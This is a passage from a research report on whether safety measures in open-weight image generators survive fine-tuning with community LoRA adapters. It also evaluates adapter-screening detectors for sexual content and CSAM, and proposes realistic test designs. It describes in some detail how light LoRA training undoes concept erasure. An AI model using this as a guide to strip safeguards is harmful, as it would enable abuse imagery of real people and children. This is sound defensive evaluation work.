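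| Creţu and colleagues, personalisation | Same | 8 per child actor | One fixed phrase with the name | DreamBooth | 1,500 | Malicious, by proxy | 3 people per dataset | Human raters |
| Creţu and colleagues, perfect filter | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 200 of Sprigatito | Real or shuffled name | LoRA with or without text encoder, rank – | – | Malicious, by proxy | 2 names, 2 methods | One author's count |

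All but one of these base models are versions of Stable Diffusion or use its design. Researchers have good reason to choose them because they take little compute to train and the erasure methods exist for them. But a defence that works on Stable Diffusion v1.4 may need substantial changes for a model with a different network design, such as FLUX.

The word "harmless" also covers very different tests. Four pictures of a dog, five kinds of household subject and 1,000 slightly suggestive drawings all count as harmless, but in these experiments only fine-tuning on the drawings removed most of a safeguard. A developer who reports that a model "withstood benign fine-tuning" therefore tells readers little unless the report also describes the pictures used.

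### Developers' tests and official guidance

Outside researchers can test only what a developer releases. For FLUX.1 [dev], Kim and colleagues had no description of the safeguards and no official fine-tuning script. A developer can compare versions of its own model with and without a safeguard, and can do this before releasing the model. OpenAI ran its fine-tuning test of gpt-oss before release, though gpt-oss is a language model.

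The public commitments that Creţu and colleagues describe concern training data. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow child-safety groups' recommendations, which include separating pictures of children from sexual content. Pledging to filter training data does not commit them to checking whether the filtering still works after fine-tuning. Checking matters even without fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion 2's developers removed pictures with a high NSFW score from the training data, but later research found that the model could still produce explicit images.

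A developer who tests the worst case, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* asks, still needs to decide what counts as passing. Creţu and colleagues offer a possible standard:

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time it takes to modify the model, t₂ is the time it takes to generate and check one picture, and t_max is a period the developer considers long enough, perhaps 20 years. For an open-weight model, they want t₁ alone to be close to t_max, so that modifying the model takes about as much effort as training a new one. In their own experiments, modifying the model took less than an hour.

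Even this standard assumes that each user has to modify the model personally. For someone who finds a suitable adapter on a hub, t₁ is only the download time.

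## Tests on adapters taken from the hubs

Researchers trained their own adapters for the controlled experiments, but a few other studies have tested adapters made by hub users. Some methods that worked well in the laboratory did worse on these adapters. Most of these studies examine what an adapter contains, so that a hub could screen it before publication. One also measures how community adapters affect a safeguard, but it tests only five.

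### Why generating pictures is a poor test

The obvious way to test an adapter is to generate images with it and inspect them, which requires knowing what to type in the prompt. *What Lurks Within?* collected the metadata of 100,200 LoRAs on Civitai and found that most list no trigger word. Many of the listed trigger words aren't English words, and they often have little to do with the images they produce.

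A program can search for a prompt that works, but this is slow. In the paper's tests, two search methods took 16 to 34 minutes to check one adapter for one concept. At that speed, one graphics card would need 6 to 14 years to check the roughly 221,000 adapters that Civitai hosted in January 2025 for a single character. The best search method was also right only about three-quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing.

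The law rules out this test for CSAM. *Evaluation without Generation* points out that attempting to generate CSAM is illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's purpose and whether or not the attempt succeeds. A speaker in a House of Lords debate warned that British testers could also be prosecuted if they created illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

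The UK has since passed a law that makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an image generator optimised for CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison, according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A researcher could therefore break the law by holding such an adapter, even without running it. The Act also lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the government was extending the planned testing defence to extreme pornography and NCII.

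This defence covers only people whom the minister authorises, so it doesn't give researchers a general exemption. It also may not be usable yet, because the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 but only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

### Checking for a particular person or character

*What Lurks Within?* proposes a test that needs neither the right prompt nor any generated pictures. The tester starts with about ten reference pictures of, say, a cartoon character, and adds noise to them. Both the original model and the adapted one then estimate the noise. If the adapter has learned the character, the adapted model should do comparatively well on these pictures. The basic measure is the difference between the two errors:

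‖ε_adapted(z_t, c) − ε‖² − ‖ε_original(z_t, c) − ε‖²

The prompt c is a problem because the tester has to guess it. The error is most informative about the subject early in denoising, when the picture is mostly noise, but it also depends heavily on the prompt then. The method therefore leaves out the adapter's changes to the cross-attention layers for those steps. A separate program learns what the errors look like for unrelated pictures and flags a concept whose errors look different.

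The researchers first tried the method on LoRAs they had trained on celebrities and cartoon characters, and it was right 92% of the time. They then downloaded 690 popular Civitai LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested each one with matching and unrelated pictures.

| Subject | Adapters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 94.0% |
| Cartoon characters | 145 | 96.9% |
| Video games | 192 | 95.8% |
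| Films | 179 | 92.7% |

These percentages are consistent with testing each adapter once for a matching concept and once for an unrelated one. If so, the method found the right concept in 657 of the 690 adapters and raised a false alarm on 39. Many of the errors involved closely related concepts, such as characters from the same film.

The method did slightly better on adapters from the hubs than in the laboratory, possibly because of how the researchers selected them. They chose the most downloaded adapters, which presumably reproduce their subjects well, and left out duplicates and adapters for styles. An obscure or badly trained adapter could be harder to check.

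The false alarms would be a bigger problem on a whole hub. Suppose 20 of the 200,000 adapters on a hub depict a particular singer. At the error rates for celebrities, the method would find about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. The method is better suited to checking a suspicious adapter or a shortlist than to searching a hub.

It also saves less time than the paper's "18–40×" suggests, because that figure applies when a tester checks the same adapter for many concepts. The first concept takes about eight minutes, which is roughly two to four times faster than the prompt searches.

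The method can't screen for CSAM, because the tester would need illegal reference pictures.

### Gaussian probing

Researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn developed Gaussian probing, which needs no reference pictures. *Evaluation without Generation* describes the procedure:

1. Load the adapter onto its base model.
2. Give the model a grid of random noise, as if to generate a picture, but no prompt.
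3. Run 30 denoising steps and record the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally, at a few chosen layers.
4. Repeat this with other noise grids, and average the activations.
5. Feed the averages to a simple classifier, which has learned from adapters whose content is known.

In the simplest version, the average is

Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) Σ_j Σ_t H_t(Δ, ν_j)

where Δ is the adapter's change to the weights, ν_j is one of m noise grids, and H_t is the set of activations at step t of T. The decoder that would turn the final latent into a picture never runs.

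A small change Δ to the weights shifts the activations by approximately JΔ, where J measures how sensitive the activations are to each weight. The method relies on this approximation, so changes that barely affect the network's computation have little influence on the result. If sexual adapters shift the activations in similar ways, a simple classifier can pick them out even when their makers used different training settings.

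#### In the laboratory

The researchers trained 1,000 LoRAs on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, with versions for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1 [dev]. They chose the rank, learning rate, number of steps and other settings at random so that a classifier couldn't distinguish the two groups by their training settings. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on a compressed copy of the raw weight changes.

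Both classifiers were almost perfect when the test adapters came from the same picture collections as the training adapters. In a harder test, with one harmless and one pornographic collection held out of training, the raw-weight classifier did better than Gaussian probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX but worse on SDXL.

The researchers nevertheless distrust raw weights as a basis for classifying adapters. They trained classifiers to tell apart adapters from two harmless collections, or from two pornographic ones. Classifiers using raw weights often succeeded, so the weights contain traces of the collection as well as its subject. Those using Gaussian probing performed close to chance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, although probing could still separate harmless from pornographic adapters.

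This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the raw-weight classifier relied on a shortcut. It did well on collections it had never seen, which it couldn't have recognised. The pornographic collections may share some incidental feature that the classifier could use, such as picture quality, but the paper doesn't establish this.

#### On Civitai

The next test used a little over 1,000 SDXL LoRAs from Civitai, about half of them sexual. The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sexual adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gaussian probing scored 0.924 and raw weights 0.920.

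Both are clearly below the near-perfect laboratory results. Real adapters come from many training programs, change different layers and often start from different community checkpoints. Their labels are also less reliable, since the researchers had to infer each adapter's purpose from its page and sample pictures.

Another difference is that on Civitai the training recipe is related to the subject, which the laboratory study had deliberately prevented.

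| Median setting | Harmless adapters | Sexual adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 32 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Steps | 1,616 | 1,776 |
| Training pictures | 360 | 590 |

Sexual adapters tend to make larger changes to the weights than the other adapters do, though the two groups overlap a lot. A classifier that used only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as the one using raw weights. When the researchers rescaled all the test adapters' changes to the same size, the raw-weight classifier's score fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly to 0.943. The raw-weight classifier had evidently relied on how people train sexual adapters as well as on what those adapters contain.

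The table is also evidence about ordinary training runs. The typical rank is at least double 16, the most common rank in the UK AI Security Institute's mostly FLUX survey. If the picture counts come from sd-scripts headers, they count a picture several times when the user sets it to repeat within a pass, so the number of different pictures is probably much smaller.

Even the randomised laboratory study missed much of this range. Its adapters were trained for 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, chosen at random, so about half had ten steps or fewer, and none had as many as the median adapter on Civitai. Random settings keep a classifier from learning to recognise one training recipe, but they don't make the adapters realistic.

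#### On models made for CSAM

For the final test, authorised organisations gave the researchers lawful access to LoRAs made to generate CSAM. The organisations kept the files throughout, and the researchers never handled any abuse images. The researchers compared these LoRAs with about 1,000 others from Civitai, which were either harmless or made for adult sexual content.

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Identified by Gaussian probing |
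|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | All |
| SDXL | 34 | All |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 74 | All |

The classifier wrongly marked under 1% of harmless adapters as CSAM on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 4.21% on FLUX. For security reasons, the researchers could use only 4 noise grids per FLUX adapter, compared with 512 for the other models, which may have made the FLUX results less precise. The classifier marked roughly 2% to 4% of the adult sexual adapters as CSAM. Some of these labels may be correct, because nobody knows all the pictures those adapters were trained on. The raw-weight classifier did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87 for separating CSAM adapters from the rest.

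These impressive results are rare direct evidence about files that hub surveys can't study. But even with all 18 adapters found, the true miss rate could be as high as about 15%, at the 95% confidence level. The corresponding limit for the 74 FLUX adapters is about 4%.

Those limits also assume that the adapters are independent of each other, which they may not be. The UK government's factsheet mentions one anonymous webpage with links to optimised models of 128 different victims. If a few people made most of the adapters in the test, their habits could make the files easier to recognise. For good reason, the paper doesn't reveal where the adapters came from, so readers can't tell whether a few people made most of them.

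A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 2,000 adapters on a hub with 200,000 harmless ones. Moderators couldn't lawfully check these by generating pictures, so they would have to rely on the uploader's history, the file's metadata or a second detector. The researchers describe their results as evidence that the groups can be separated under these conditions, not as proof of near-perfect detection in practice.

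### Reading the weights directly

The UK AI Security Institute's detector doesn't run the image model at all. Africa and colleagues start from the fact that any weight change can be written as a sum of simple parts, in order of strength:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In the first part, v₁ is the input pattern that triggers the change, u₁ is the direction in which the change pushes the layer's output, and σ₁ is the strength of the change. The detector takes u₁, the leading left singular vector, from each attention layer in a set and joins these vectors into one list. A simple classifier then compares this list with the lists from adapters whose subject is known.

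The idea is that v₁ mostly reflects when the adapter acts, and u₁ reflects what it adds to the picture. Because u₁ has a fixed length, the size of the change doesn't affect the detector, whereas it had caused errors in the raw-weight classifier on Civitai. The calculation doesn't need a graphics card.

The Institute used the age of the people in the pictures as a harmless proxy for CSAM. It trained 300 LoRAs on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. The detector separated the three groups with an average AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. Gaussian probing did slightly better on a broader test with seven kinds of subject (0.986 versus 0.976), and combining the two methods raised the AUROC on that test to about 0.995.

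A screen also has to avoid flagging the unrelated adapters on a hub. The Institute tested the age detector on 627 adapters for birds, scenes, textures and other subjects, and the detector never assigned one to an age group with more than 70% confidence.

However, the 0.993 comes from a single collection of faces. Africa and colleagues tested a change of source only with birds. The AUROC was 0.957 when the training data included both sources, but fell to between 0.77 and 0.85 when they trained on one source and tested on the other. The age detector's AUROC might fall by a similar amount on real users' pictures.

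Africa and colleagues also warn that each of their adapters holds one concept, while real ones may hold several in varying proportions. The detector uses only the strongest direction in each layer, so a secondary subject could be hard to detect. They partly tested this with 270 adapters trained on mixtures of pictures of children and adults. The detector's confidence that an adapter depicted children rose steadily with the share of pictures showing children, and passed the midpoint when that share was about 55%.

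An age detector should also flag the many harmless adapters that depict children, such as those made to illustrate picture books. A hub would therefore need to combine it with a detector for sexual content, and even then an adapter trained on clothed children and nude adults might look much like one trained on abuse images. The Institute trained all the adapters in its accuracy tests itself, so there is no measured error rate for hub files.

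### Community adapters on top of a protected one

Screening doesn't help when the adapter is harmless but someone else misuses it, for instance by loading a LoRA of the uploader's face onto a checkpoint that draws nudity. In *LoRAShield*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that the hub edit the LoRA before publishing it, so that it works for ordinary pictures but not for content the owner wants to block.

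The method changes how the adapted model responds to certain words. Let c_bad be the encoded text for the blocked content and c_safe the text for a harmless alternative. The program replaces the LoRA's original change ΔW with a new one, ΔW_new, that minimises approximately

‖(W + ΔW_new)c_bad − (W + ΔW)c_safe‖² + η‖ΔW_new − ΔW‖²

The first term makes the blocked words act like the harmless ones. The second term, weighted by η, keeps the new LoRA close to the original. A language model suggests related words so that the block covers more than one word. Editing takes about 14 seconds per LoRA and doesn't require the owner's training pictures.

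Chen and colleagues blocked nudity in two style LoRAs they had trained, then ran them on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two popular community checkpoints, DreamShaper and Realistic Vision. With the block, scores from the NudeNet nudity detector fell from between 0.28 and 0.74 to between 0.02 and 0.13. The block therefore worked even on community-retrained checkpoints, which few safeguard tests include.

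They then combined one of the style LoRAs with five popular LoRAs from Civitai, using DreamShaper as the checkpoint.

| Combination | Nudity score, original | Nudity score, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Style LoRA alone | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| With a clothing-adjustment LoRA | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| With a background LoRA | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| With a traditional-dress LoRA | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| With a pose LoRA | 0.06 | 0.00 |
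| With a celebrity LoRA | 0.06 | 0.00 |

In the clothing-adjustment row, which is the most informative, the block still prevented most of the nudity, although the score rose from 0.02 to 0.08. The last three rows are much less informative because those combinations rarely produced nudity even without the block. Five adapters are too few to represent a hub, and none appears to be mainly for explicit pictures.

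In the main tests, Chen and colleagues edited the portrait LoRAs to block blood rather than nudity. They also edited one actress's LoRA from Civitai to block explicit pictures and describe this as a success, but give no count. Preventing NCII is one of the main reasons to want the method, but these tests provide little evidence of how well it would do so. The paper acknowledges that the method can make misuse harder but can't stop a determined person.

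### The tests that are still missing

LoRAShield protects an adapter, whereas concept erasure protects a whole checkpoint. No published study seems to have taken an erased checkpoint, attached a broad sample of ordinary hub adapters, and measured how much of the erased content came back. Such a study would most directly test whether the adapters people share weaken concept erasure.

This test would also be fairly easy to run. Most erasure methods were designed for models like Stable Diffusion 1.x, as *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) points out, and Civitai has tens of thousands of LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A tester could attach a random thousand of them, one at a time, to an erased version of the model and run the same prompts with each.

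Tests on these adapters might show less loss of protection than the controlled experiments did. Most existing LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were trained on unprotected models, so their training had no safeguard to undo, unlike that of the LoRAs Kim and colleagues trained on protected models. Attaching an existing LoRA to an erased checkpoint would resemble Modular LoRA, where most of the protection against nudity survived. Adapters made for sexual content could still bring it back by supplying it themselves. If a developer released only the protected version of a new model, users would have to train on that version, and the less favourable results from training on protected models would apply.

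Researchers can't use existing hub files to answer this question for an unreleased safeguard. The files are better for testing whether a detector can handle messy real files, how training habits vary with the subject, and whether a safeguard still works with popular add-ons.

Combinations of adapters are much harder to cover. 221,000 adapters make about 24 billion possible pairs, though many are incompatible. *Evaluation without Generation* deliberately leaves out merging and combinations, and *What Lurks Within?* tests only one LoRA at a time. Two adapters could each pass a screen and still produce prohibited pictures together. Testers could choose realistic combinations from the records of posted images, but those records leave out most of what people generate.

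Samples taken from the hubs contain no private adapters. A company that trains LoRAs for its users could screen each file before the user downloads it, but nobody can do this for people who train at home. Researchers also can't assume that a detector would have the same error rates on private files as on public ones.

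## Do the simulated cases match the observed ones?

Nearly all the evidence on how safeguards survive fine-tuning comes from runs that researchers designed. The table compares these runs with ordinary practice, but only some of the differences could change a test's conclusion. The middle column describes common choices in tests, though some tests depart from them.

| Feature | In published tests | On the hubs |
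|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mostly Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, as released | FLUX, SDXL, Pony and Stable Diffusion 1.5, in shares that vary by hub; often a community checkpoint |
| Number of pictures | 3–8, or about 1,000 and up | About 20–200, by uploaders' accounts |
| Subject | Pets, household objects, Pokémon, general photographs, or the erased concept itself | Characters (about half of Civitai's models), real people (about 15%), styles, sexual content |
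| Captions | Sentences from a program, or one fixed phrase | Anime-board tags in over 70% of the files that researchers could classify |
| Method | LoRA, DreamBooth or full fine-tuning | Mostly LoRA |
| Rank | 4–32 | Most often 16, but a median of 64 for sexual SDXL LoRAs |
| Modules | Often attention layers only | Attention layers only in 13% |
| Text encoder | Varies, often unstated | Trained in about half of the detailed headers |
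| Trigger word | A rare token, in DreamBooth runs | A rare token in 12% of the detailed headers |
| Stacking and merging | Almost never | Routine, but nobody has measured how common |
| Aim | Clearly harmless or clearly harmful | Mixed, and often impossible to tell |
| What counts as harm | Nudity, guns or an art style, on fixed prompts | Often depends on who is in the picture and whether they agreed |

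### Where tests and practice agree

Tests match practice most closely in fine-tuning method and rank. LoRA is the most common method on the hubs, and most of the recent tests include it. Africa and colleagues gave their own test adapters ranks chosen at random from 8, 16 and 32. These three values account for 65.5% of the ranks in their survey, and adding rank 4 brings the total to 83%.

Some tests also use a realistic number of pictures. Kim and colleagues tried training sets of 5 to 848 pictures, a range that covers the sizes uploaders describe, and GIFT's developers used 20 pictures per art style.

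Rank varies with the subject, so the agreement on rank is weaker than it looks. In the Civitai sample from *Evaluation without Generation*, at least half of the sexual SDXL LoRAs had a rank of 64 or more, and at least a quarter had 256 or more. A tester who uses only ranks from 8 to 32 therefore covers most adapters but misses at least half of the sexual ones in that sample.

This gap matters only if the safeguard passes, because a rank-64 LoRA can make every change that a rank-4 LoRA can make to the same layers. A safeguard that fails at rank 4 is therefore vulnerable at higher ranks too. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) shows how little fine-tuning it takes to make a safeguard fail. The researchers erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, then trained a rank-4 LoRA on the attention layers of each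 erased model for only 100 steps. The training set had 2,000 generated Van Gogh pictures, but at one picture per step, each run used at most 100 of them.

The paper's own method, CeFlune, kept the style out of 99% of test pictures before this training and out of none afterwards. Four other methods kept it out of between 1.5% and 18.5% after the training, and only AdvUnlearn still worked fairly well, at 72.5%. The five failures are convincing because the attack was so mild. AdvUnlearn's result is much less informative because adapters are typically trained for longer than this. The median SDXL adapter in the Civitai sample had more than 1,600 training steps.

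### Which differences matter

Small differences in training can change a test's result. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested Glaze, a tool that makes subtle changes to an artist's pictures so that a model trained on them learns the style badly. The researchers used the same base model as Glaze's developers and a standard Hugging Face training script that nobody had designed to defeat Glaze. The script differed only slightly from the developers' own, but Glaze's protection became much weaker.

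The paper concludes from this that earlier evaluations underestimated moderately resourceful forgers. It argues that a protection has to work across all plausible scripts and settings, because artists can't choose which ones a forger uses. Glaze protects pictures rather than models, but the developer of an open-weight model has the same problem.

#### The subject of the pictures

For concept erasure, the subject of the training pictures probably matters more than the script. In Kim and colleagues' tests, training on suggestive Danbooru drawings undid much more of the protection against nudity than training on Pokémon did. The choice among unrelated subjects seems to matter much less. When Li, Xiong and colleagues erased guns with ResAlign and then trained the model on a dog, a person or a vase, ordinary requests for a gun succeeded 8%, 10% and 12% of the time, respectively. With about 50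 prompts, these rates differ by only one or two pictures.

How much fine-tuning weakens a safeguard seems to depend on how close the training pictures are to the erased concept. The harmless sets that researchers favour are further from nudity than much of what hub users train on. Many popular adapters depict women, and about half of those with readable captions have at least one sexual tag. Tests on dogs and Pokémon therefore probably understate how often ordinary users weaken a safeguard against nudity, though they may be about right for a safeguard against guns.

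#### The checkpoint underneath

An even bigger gap is that most tests start from an official release with a freshly added safeguard, rather than from a community checkpoint. If retraining or merging has already removed the safeguard from a community checkpoint, the effect of any adapter the user then loads hardly matters.

The age of the base model matters less, at least for showing that a problem exists. Exact failure rates from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to newer designs, but the same weakness appears in them. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), people judged pictures from edited models before and after LoRA training. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the safety edit had cut unsafe pictures from 10 to 2, and fine-tuning partly reversed this. On FLUX, 12 of the 43 pictures judged safe before fine-tuning moved to another category afterward. The samples are small,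 but both suggest that fine-tuning can weaken a safety edit.

#### The method and length of training

Alam and colleagues built the SPQR benchmark around three fine-tuning profiles that they describe as typical in practice. "Lite" trains a LoRA for 1 to 3 passes through the data, "Moderate" trains the cross-attention layers for 3 to 8 passes, and "Standard" trains all the weights for 10 to 20 passes. The training sets have between 1,000 and 50,000 images. The benchmark's main results use Standard, although full fine-tunes are rare on Civitai.

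The choice of profile changes which safeguard looks best. UCE ranks second of 11 methods under Standard and seventh under Lite, while Scissorhands rises from eighth to third. Lite gives the best score outright for five methods, ties for two, and does worse than Standard for the other four. Lite also trains for much less time, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of stopping early.

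The differences in harm between the ranked methods may be small. The robustness score is 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the change in harmfulness, so 0.5 means no change and a higher score means the model became less harmful. If Δ is in percentage points, as the paper's other formulas suggest, the best and worst methods under Standard are less than six points apart. The changes in rank are a reason to test realistic profiles, but they are not strong evidence about which safeguard to choose.

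#### Captions, text encoders and trigger words

Nobody seems to have tested whether caption style affects a safeguard. Kim and colleagues used Danbooru pictures but had a program caption them in ordinary language, so even their test lacks the tags many hobbyists train with.

Text-encoder training has a clearer effect, as Creţu and colleagues found with Sprigatito, and about half of the detailed headers record it.

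Rare trigger words and regularisation images are less of a concern. Few hub users seem to include regularisation images, so tests that use them could make a safeguard look more durable than it is in practice, but nobody has measured this.

#### What counts as harm

A nudity detector counts exposed bodies, but it can't distinguish an invented person from a former classmate, or a picture made with consent from one made without it. A safeguard could therefore halve the detector's count but do little to prevent NCII, if the remaining pictures are the ones users made of real people. A test of text-to-image fine-tuning also doesn't cover abuse in which someone alters a single photograph with an editing model.

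### Typical tests and severe tests

One reply is that a test doesn't have to match typical fine-tuning as long as it is severe enough. A developer can't choose who fine-tunes an open-weight model, and one capable person can remove the safeguard and upload the result for others to use without any skill. If a safeguard survives an attack stronger than anything users will try, the average hobbyist's learning rate hardly matters.

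Developers of open-weight models rarely report testing for misuse under fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models, and none mentioned such a test. For a developer without one, running a severe test is probably a better use of money than perfecting a typical one.

A severe test sets an upper limit on the risk only if its fine-tuning is at least as heavy as what communities do, and the fine-tuning in published tests is far lighter. The table counts training examples, including repeats.

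| Training run | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Van Gogh LoRA | 100 |
| Kim and colleagues, main test | 20,000 |
| Alam and colleagues, largest possible Standard run | 1 million |
| Illustrious v0.1 | 150 million |

A safeguard in the base model would have had to withstand the training that produced Illustrious, even though Onoma AI Research wasn't trying to break one. That training used 150 times as many examples as the largest possible Standard run. A safeguard that withstands a few thousand steps may therefore stop only hobbyists who train alone.

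More training is not always a harsher test either. In some of Kim and colleagues' runs on small training sets, nudity returned early and then faded.

The other objection to relying on severe tests is that nearly all current safeguards fail them. If every safeguard fails, a developer can't use the test to choose between them or to tell whether a weak safeguard is still worth having.

Stable Diffusion 2's developers filtered explicit pictures out of its training data. The filter would fail a severe test, because a determined user could have trained the content back in. Yet Kamachee and colleagues found only 186 models tagged NSFW for Stable Diffusion 2.x on Civitai, compared with 37,075 for 1.x and 19,015 for SDXL. They argue that even an imperfect barrier reduces harm.

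The same figures also suggest that people had abandoned Stable Diffusion 2.x for nearly everything, not only NSFW content. The ratio of NSFW to other models was 0.20 for 2.x and 0.49 for 1.x, which implies roughly 900 other models for 2.x and 76,000 for 1.x. The filter may have been a major reason, but users also complained about how 2.x drew celebrities and imitated artists, and they could keep using the older model. So the case shows that a barrier that fails in the worst case can coincide with far less misuse of that model, but not that overall misuse fell.

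Claims about accidental loss of a safeguard need to be based on typical cases. A company that lets customers train adapters on its servers wants to know how often a harmless training job will damage the safeguard. A tester can't measure that by training on thousands of pornographic pictures.

The best choice of test therefore depends on how strong the safeguard is. A severe test adds little if the safeguard already fails after 100 steps on a rank-4 LoRA, and a typical test would add little if the safeguard survived retraining on the scale of Illustrious. Most current safeguards seem to fall in between. Some ordinary runs weaken them and others don't, so the test result depends on the mix of runs.

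### How the mix changes the answer

This example shows how much the mix of adapters can affect a safeguard's measured failure rate, meaning the share of adapters that make a protected model produce the blocked content again. The failure rates below are invented, but the mix is the one Hawkins and colleagues found for FLUX LoRAs on Civitai.

| Kind of adapter | Failure rate (invented) | Share of uploads | Share of downloads |
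|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | 10% | 35% | 21% |
| Sexual | 90% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Everything else | 5% | 59.7% | 67% |
| **Average failure rate** | | **11.3%** | **16.3%** |

The average weighted by uploads is

0.35 × 10% + 0.053 × 90% + 0.597 × 5% = 11.3%

The safeguard and the adapters are the same in both columns, but the average is almost 50% higher when the tester weights by downloads. A tester who trained only on harmless subjects from the last group would report 5%, and one who trained only on pornography would report 90%. These two figures and the two averages would all be correct, but each measures something different.

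The sexual adapters are about a twentieth of uploads but contribute 4.8 of the 11.3 points. When weighted by downloads, they contribute 10.8 of the 16.3 points. An error in their failure rate therefore matters more than their share of uploads suggests.

The calculation treats the groups as disjoint, but they overlap. Hawkins and colleagues found 130 FLUX models that were both sexual and of a real person, mostly on Civitai. If all 130 were on Civitai and failed as often as other sexual adapters, the upload average would be 11.1%, almost the same as before. If they failed as often as other real-person adapters, it would be 7.7%. A real test should treat these models as a separate group, especially since they are the most obviously suited to NCII.

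Community checkpoints could matter more than any of this. Suppose half of the adapters run on a checkpoint that has already lost the safeguard (this share is also invented). Those adapters would have a 100% failure rate whatever they do, raising the upload average from 11.3% to about 56%.

### A better-grounded test

A tester could start by sampling recipes from real adapters. Copying all the settings from one file would be better than drawing each separately, which would lose the correlations between them. For example, sexual SDXL adapters tend to have higher ranks and learning rates than others. Most files lack a detailed header, but the tester can still read the rank and the modules from the weights. For the missing settings, the tester could try several plausible values and report whether the result changes.

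A simple random sample would contain too few of the rarer adapters. If the true failure rate for sexual adapters is around 90%, measuring it to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 35 of them. Sexual adapters make up 5.3% of uploads, so a random sample would need about 660 adapters to include that many. Taking 35 from each group requires much less testing. Reporting each group separately and publishing the weights used for any average would let readers who care about downloads, or about one kind of harm, calculate their own averages.

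For language models, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measured the loss of safety in 14 fine-tunes chosen from a census of small text models on Hugging Face. Nine were built on one Llama model and five on one Qwen model, and some had been intentionally made unsafe by their makers. The sample is too small to represent a hub and was chosen partly for documentation, but it includes fine-tuning choices that the researchers might not have thought to simulate.

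For image models, the sample should cover more than adapters. It should include:

- **Popular checkpoints.** For an existing safeguard, the tester can apply it to widely used community checkpoints. For a new base model, none exist yet, so the tester could retrain the protected model on a larger scale and merge it with an unprotected relative in different proportions.
- **Stacks.** The tester can take real combinations from Civitai's records of posted images, and add some that pair a character with a style.
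- **Different prompts.** The prompts should include anime-board tags as well as ordinary English, and innocent requests as well as explicit ones. It is a different kind of failure if a model produces nudity that nobody asked for.
- **A severe case.** The tester should state the budget in pictures, steps and computing time, and measure harm throughout the run. If the harm is still rising when the money runs out, the result is not a ceiling.

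The sample also needs a date, because it will quickly become outdated. FLUX became a major base for real-person adapters within five months of its release, and Civitai's ban then removed these adapters from the largest hub. Updating the sample yearly would probably be enough if the tester kept some old recipes so that results stayed comparable across years.

### Cost, consent and the risk of helping abusers

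The typical part of this test would be affordable, at less than $10,000 in computing time to compare ten safeguards. Each safeguard would require 140 adapters, one for each recipe in four groups of 35. Training them at about two hours each would take 280 hours on one graphics card, which would cost $560 to $840 even at the price of a rented H100. Generating 200 pictures per adapter, at five seconds each, would add about 39 hours.

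Simulating a severe case on the scale of a community checkpoint costs much more. At Chroma's scale, comparing ten safeguards would take over 60,000 H100 hours and cost perhaps $120,000 to $180,000. That cost is reasonable for a company about to release a major model, but not for most academic groups.

The bigger obstacles are legal and ethical. A tester shouldn't reproduce the real-person group by downloading adapters of strangers and prompting for nudity. It is safer to copy the training recipes and use invented faces, or the faces of volunteers who have agreed to exactly this use. Invented faces may be easier or harder for a model to learn than real ones, but the loss of realism is worth accepting.

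Sexual training data raises the same problem. *Evaluation without Generation* screened its adult picture collections for CSAM but acknowledged that NCII might remain. It committed to deleting the collections and the adapters trained on them. Pictures licensed from consenting adults would be better, though they would cost more and might be less varied than those hub users collect.

For CSAM adapters, lawful stand-ins and work by authorised organisations have to take the place of a representative sample.

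A realistic test could also help abusers by identifying the easiest way to undo a safeguard. Ranks, learning rates and picture counts are already in public guides, so publishing their distribution adds little risk. Ranking recipes by how quickly they restore blocked content would add more risk. Africa and colleagues faced a similar choice with their detector and withheld the details of two evasion techniques that had worked moderately well. Researchers who run a fine-tuning test could publish results for each group and share the most damaging recipes only with developers and other researchers who can check them.

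Another reason to keep some recipes private is that defences such as ResAlign and SHACE use simulated fine-tuning during development, so a developer who knew every recipe in a test could prepare for those and little else. Li, Xiong and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing SHACE on two fine-tuning methods, BOFT and LoHa, that were not used to choose which attention heads to protect. After fine-tuning with either method, requests for a gun succeeded 4% of the time with SHACE, compared with 14% and 12% with ResAlign. The test should also have used unfamiliar training pictures, and messier ones than a few photographs of a dog.
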